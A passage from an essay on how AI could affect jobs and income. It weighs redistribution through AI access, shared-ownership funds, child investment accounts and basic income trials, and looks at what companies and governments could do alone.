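Redistribution can also focus on what people have rather than how companies behave. OpenAI's June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) emphasises access. The company offers a free version of ChatGPT and supports affordable access, training, and regional centres that would help small businesses adopt AI. The agenda mentions a more ambitious plan for "portable benefits, tax modernization, public wealth funds, and adaptive safety nets" but gives no amounts or dates.

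Estonia is trying the access approach in schools. Its AI Leap programme, which began in September 2025, set out to give free AI tools to 20,000 older secondary pupils and train their teachers. The Nigerian trial suggests teacher-guided lessons can work, while the Kenyan business owners, who had an adviser but no such guidance, gained nothing on average. Access also doesn't provide an income, and the hotel owner's free translations help her only while tourists can afford to stay.

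Sam Altman proposed a form of shared ownership in his 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything". Large American companies would pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, into a fund for citizens. A tax on land would also go into the fund. If citizens kept every share, they would own about 22 percent of these companies after ten years (1 − 0.975¹⁰) and half after about 27. Companies and their current shareholders would resist, and some firms might move abroad or avoid listing their shares.

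In *Don't go quietly into the AI night*, Cohen (2026) sets Altman's promise to "directly distribute ownership and wealth to citizens" and Elon Musk's "universal high income" beside the same industry's warnings of mass unemployment. Cohen, who runs a company that builds software for AI agents, fears that people would depend on the goodwill of a small group that controls the strongest systems, a worry that owning shares would partly address.

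The United States has begun a small scheme to spread ownership. The 2025 tax law puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families can add up to $5,000 a year. If the investments earn 7 percent a year, the government's $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. If the family also adds the full $5,000 every year, the account would hold about $173,000. The scheme could therefore leave rich children even further ahead.

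### What cash payments have shown

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. Several trials have tested something close to it. In the largest American one, which Altman helped fund, the research group OpenResearch paid 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group $50 a month. In the first results, published in 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and earned about $1,500 less a year than the comparison group. They spent more on basic needs and on helping relatives, but did not move into clearly better jobs.

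In Finland, 2,000 unemployed people received €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, which they kept if they found work. They worked slightly more than the comparison group and reported better wellbeing, although a change in the benefit rules during the trial made the result harder to interpret. In rural Kenya, payments that the charity GiveDirectly promised for 12 years did not reduce work overall in the first two years. Many recipients left paid jobs to run their own small businesses.

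These trials are good evidence against the fear that people given money stop working. But they provide little evidence about a world with hardly any paid work, because the recipients lived among people who still had jobs, paid taxes and bought what the recipients sold. Most payments were too small to replace a wage, and the American and Finnish ones ended. Nobody has tested what happens to people's skills, friendships or political influence when everyone lives on such payments for decades.

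Alaska comes closer in some respects. It has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and economists have found no fall in overall employment, though more people work part-time. But the dividend was only $1,000 in 2025. The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, went further in November 2025, when it began paying every resident citizen roughly $200 every three months.

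A larger payment of $1,000 a month to each of about 265 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, a little over a tenth of GDP. Taxes on wages fund much of what governments spend now, so a basic income that replaced wages would have to be funded mostly by taxes on profits, land or computing. If AI doubled output, the same payment would take about a twentieth of GDP.

### If AI could do every job

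If AI could do every task better than people, a person who stepped in would rarely improve the result. White-box agents would then mainly help people check that AI was doing what they wanted. This would still help people control AI, but it would provide few jobs.

OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that gives its author's personal views, imagines a company run almost entirely by AI. If people only slowed the company down, its owners would have a strong reason to give up control. Neither equal taxes nor a union whose members the company no longer needed could stop them.

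Acemoglu and his co-authors answer that AGI is probably distant, and that planning as if it were certain is foolish. They want tools for "numerous possible futures", many of them without AGI. This is a good reason to build the tools now, since a nurse or an electrician could use one for years before any AGI arrived. But it doesn't show that the tools would protect workers if AGI did arrive.

Of the three approaches, only redistribution could still provide most people with an income. But if people lose their jobs, they may also lose the political power to obtain it, so a share in AI companies is easier to win while those companies still need employees and wage-earning customers.

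### Acting alone

Some companies could use AI to extend their employees' work without waiting for a law. Johnson told MIT Sloan that replacing people with machines is "just too easy", and argued that companies can do better by finding new things for employees to do. Rivals can buy the same AI, he thinks, but they can't easily copy the expertise that employees build with it. This strategy works as long as customers pay for what the employees add. If competing companies differ only in cost, one that kept its employees would lose business to one that replaced them.

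Governments have the most freedom over services that people use where they live. A country can decide how its schools and clinics use AI, because a school in Ghana doesn't compete with one in California for pupils. It can also lower taxes on wages without other countries doing the same, if it finds the money elsewhere. Raising taxes on AI companies is harder, because they can move data centres and profits to countries with lower taxes.

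The United States could pay its citizens from the profits of AI companies because most of the leading ones are American. The Marshall Islands can pay its citizens from a trust fund built with American money. Kenya has neither advantage, but since 2021 it has taxed foreign digital companies on what they earn from Kenyan users. The tax would raise some money when a Nairobi shop subscribes to an AI service, but none when an American bank moves its calls from a Nairobi call centre to an AI service in California, because no sale takes place in Kenya.
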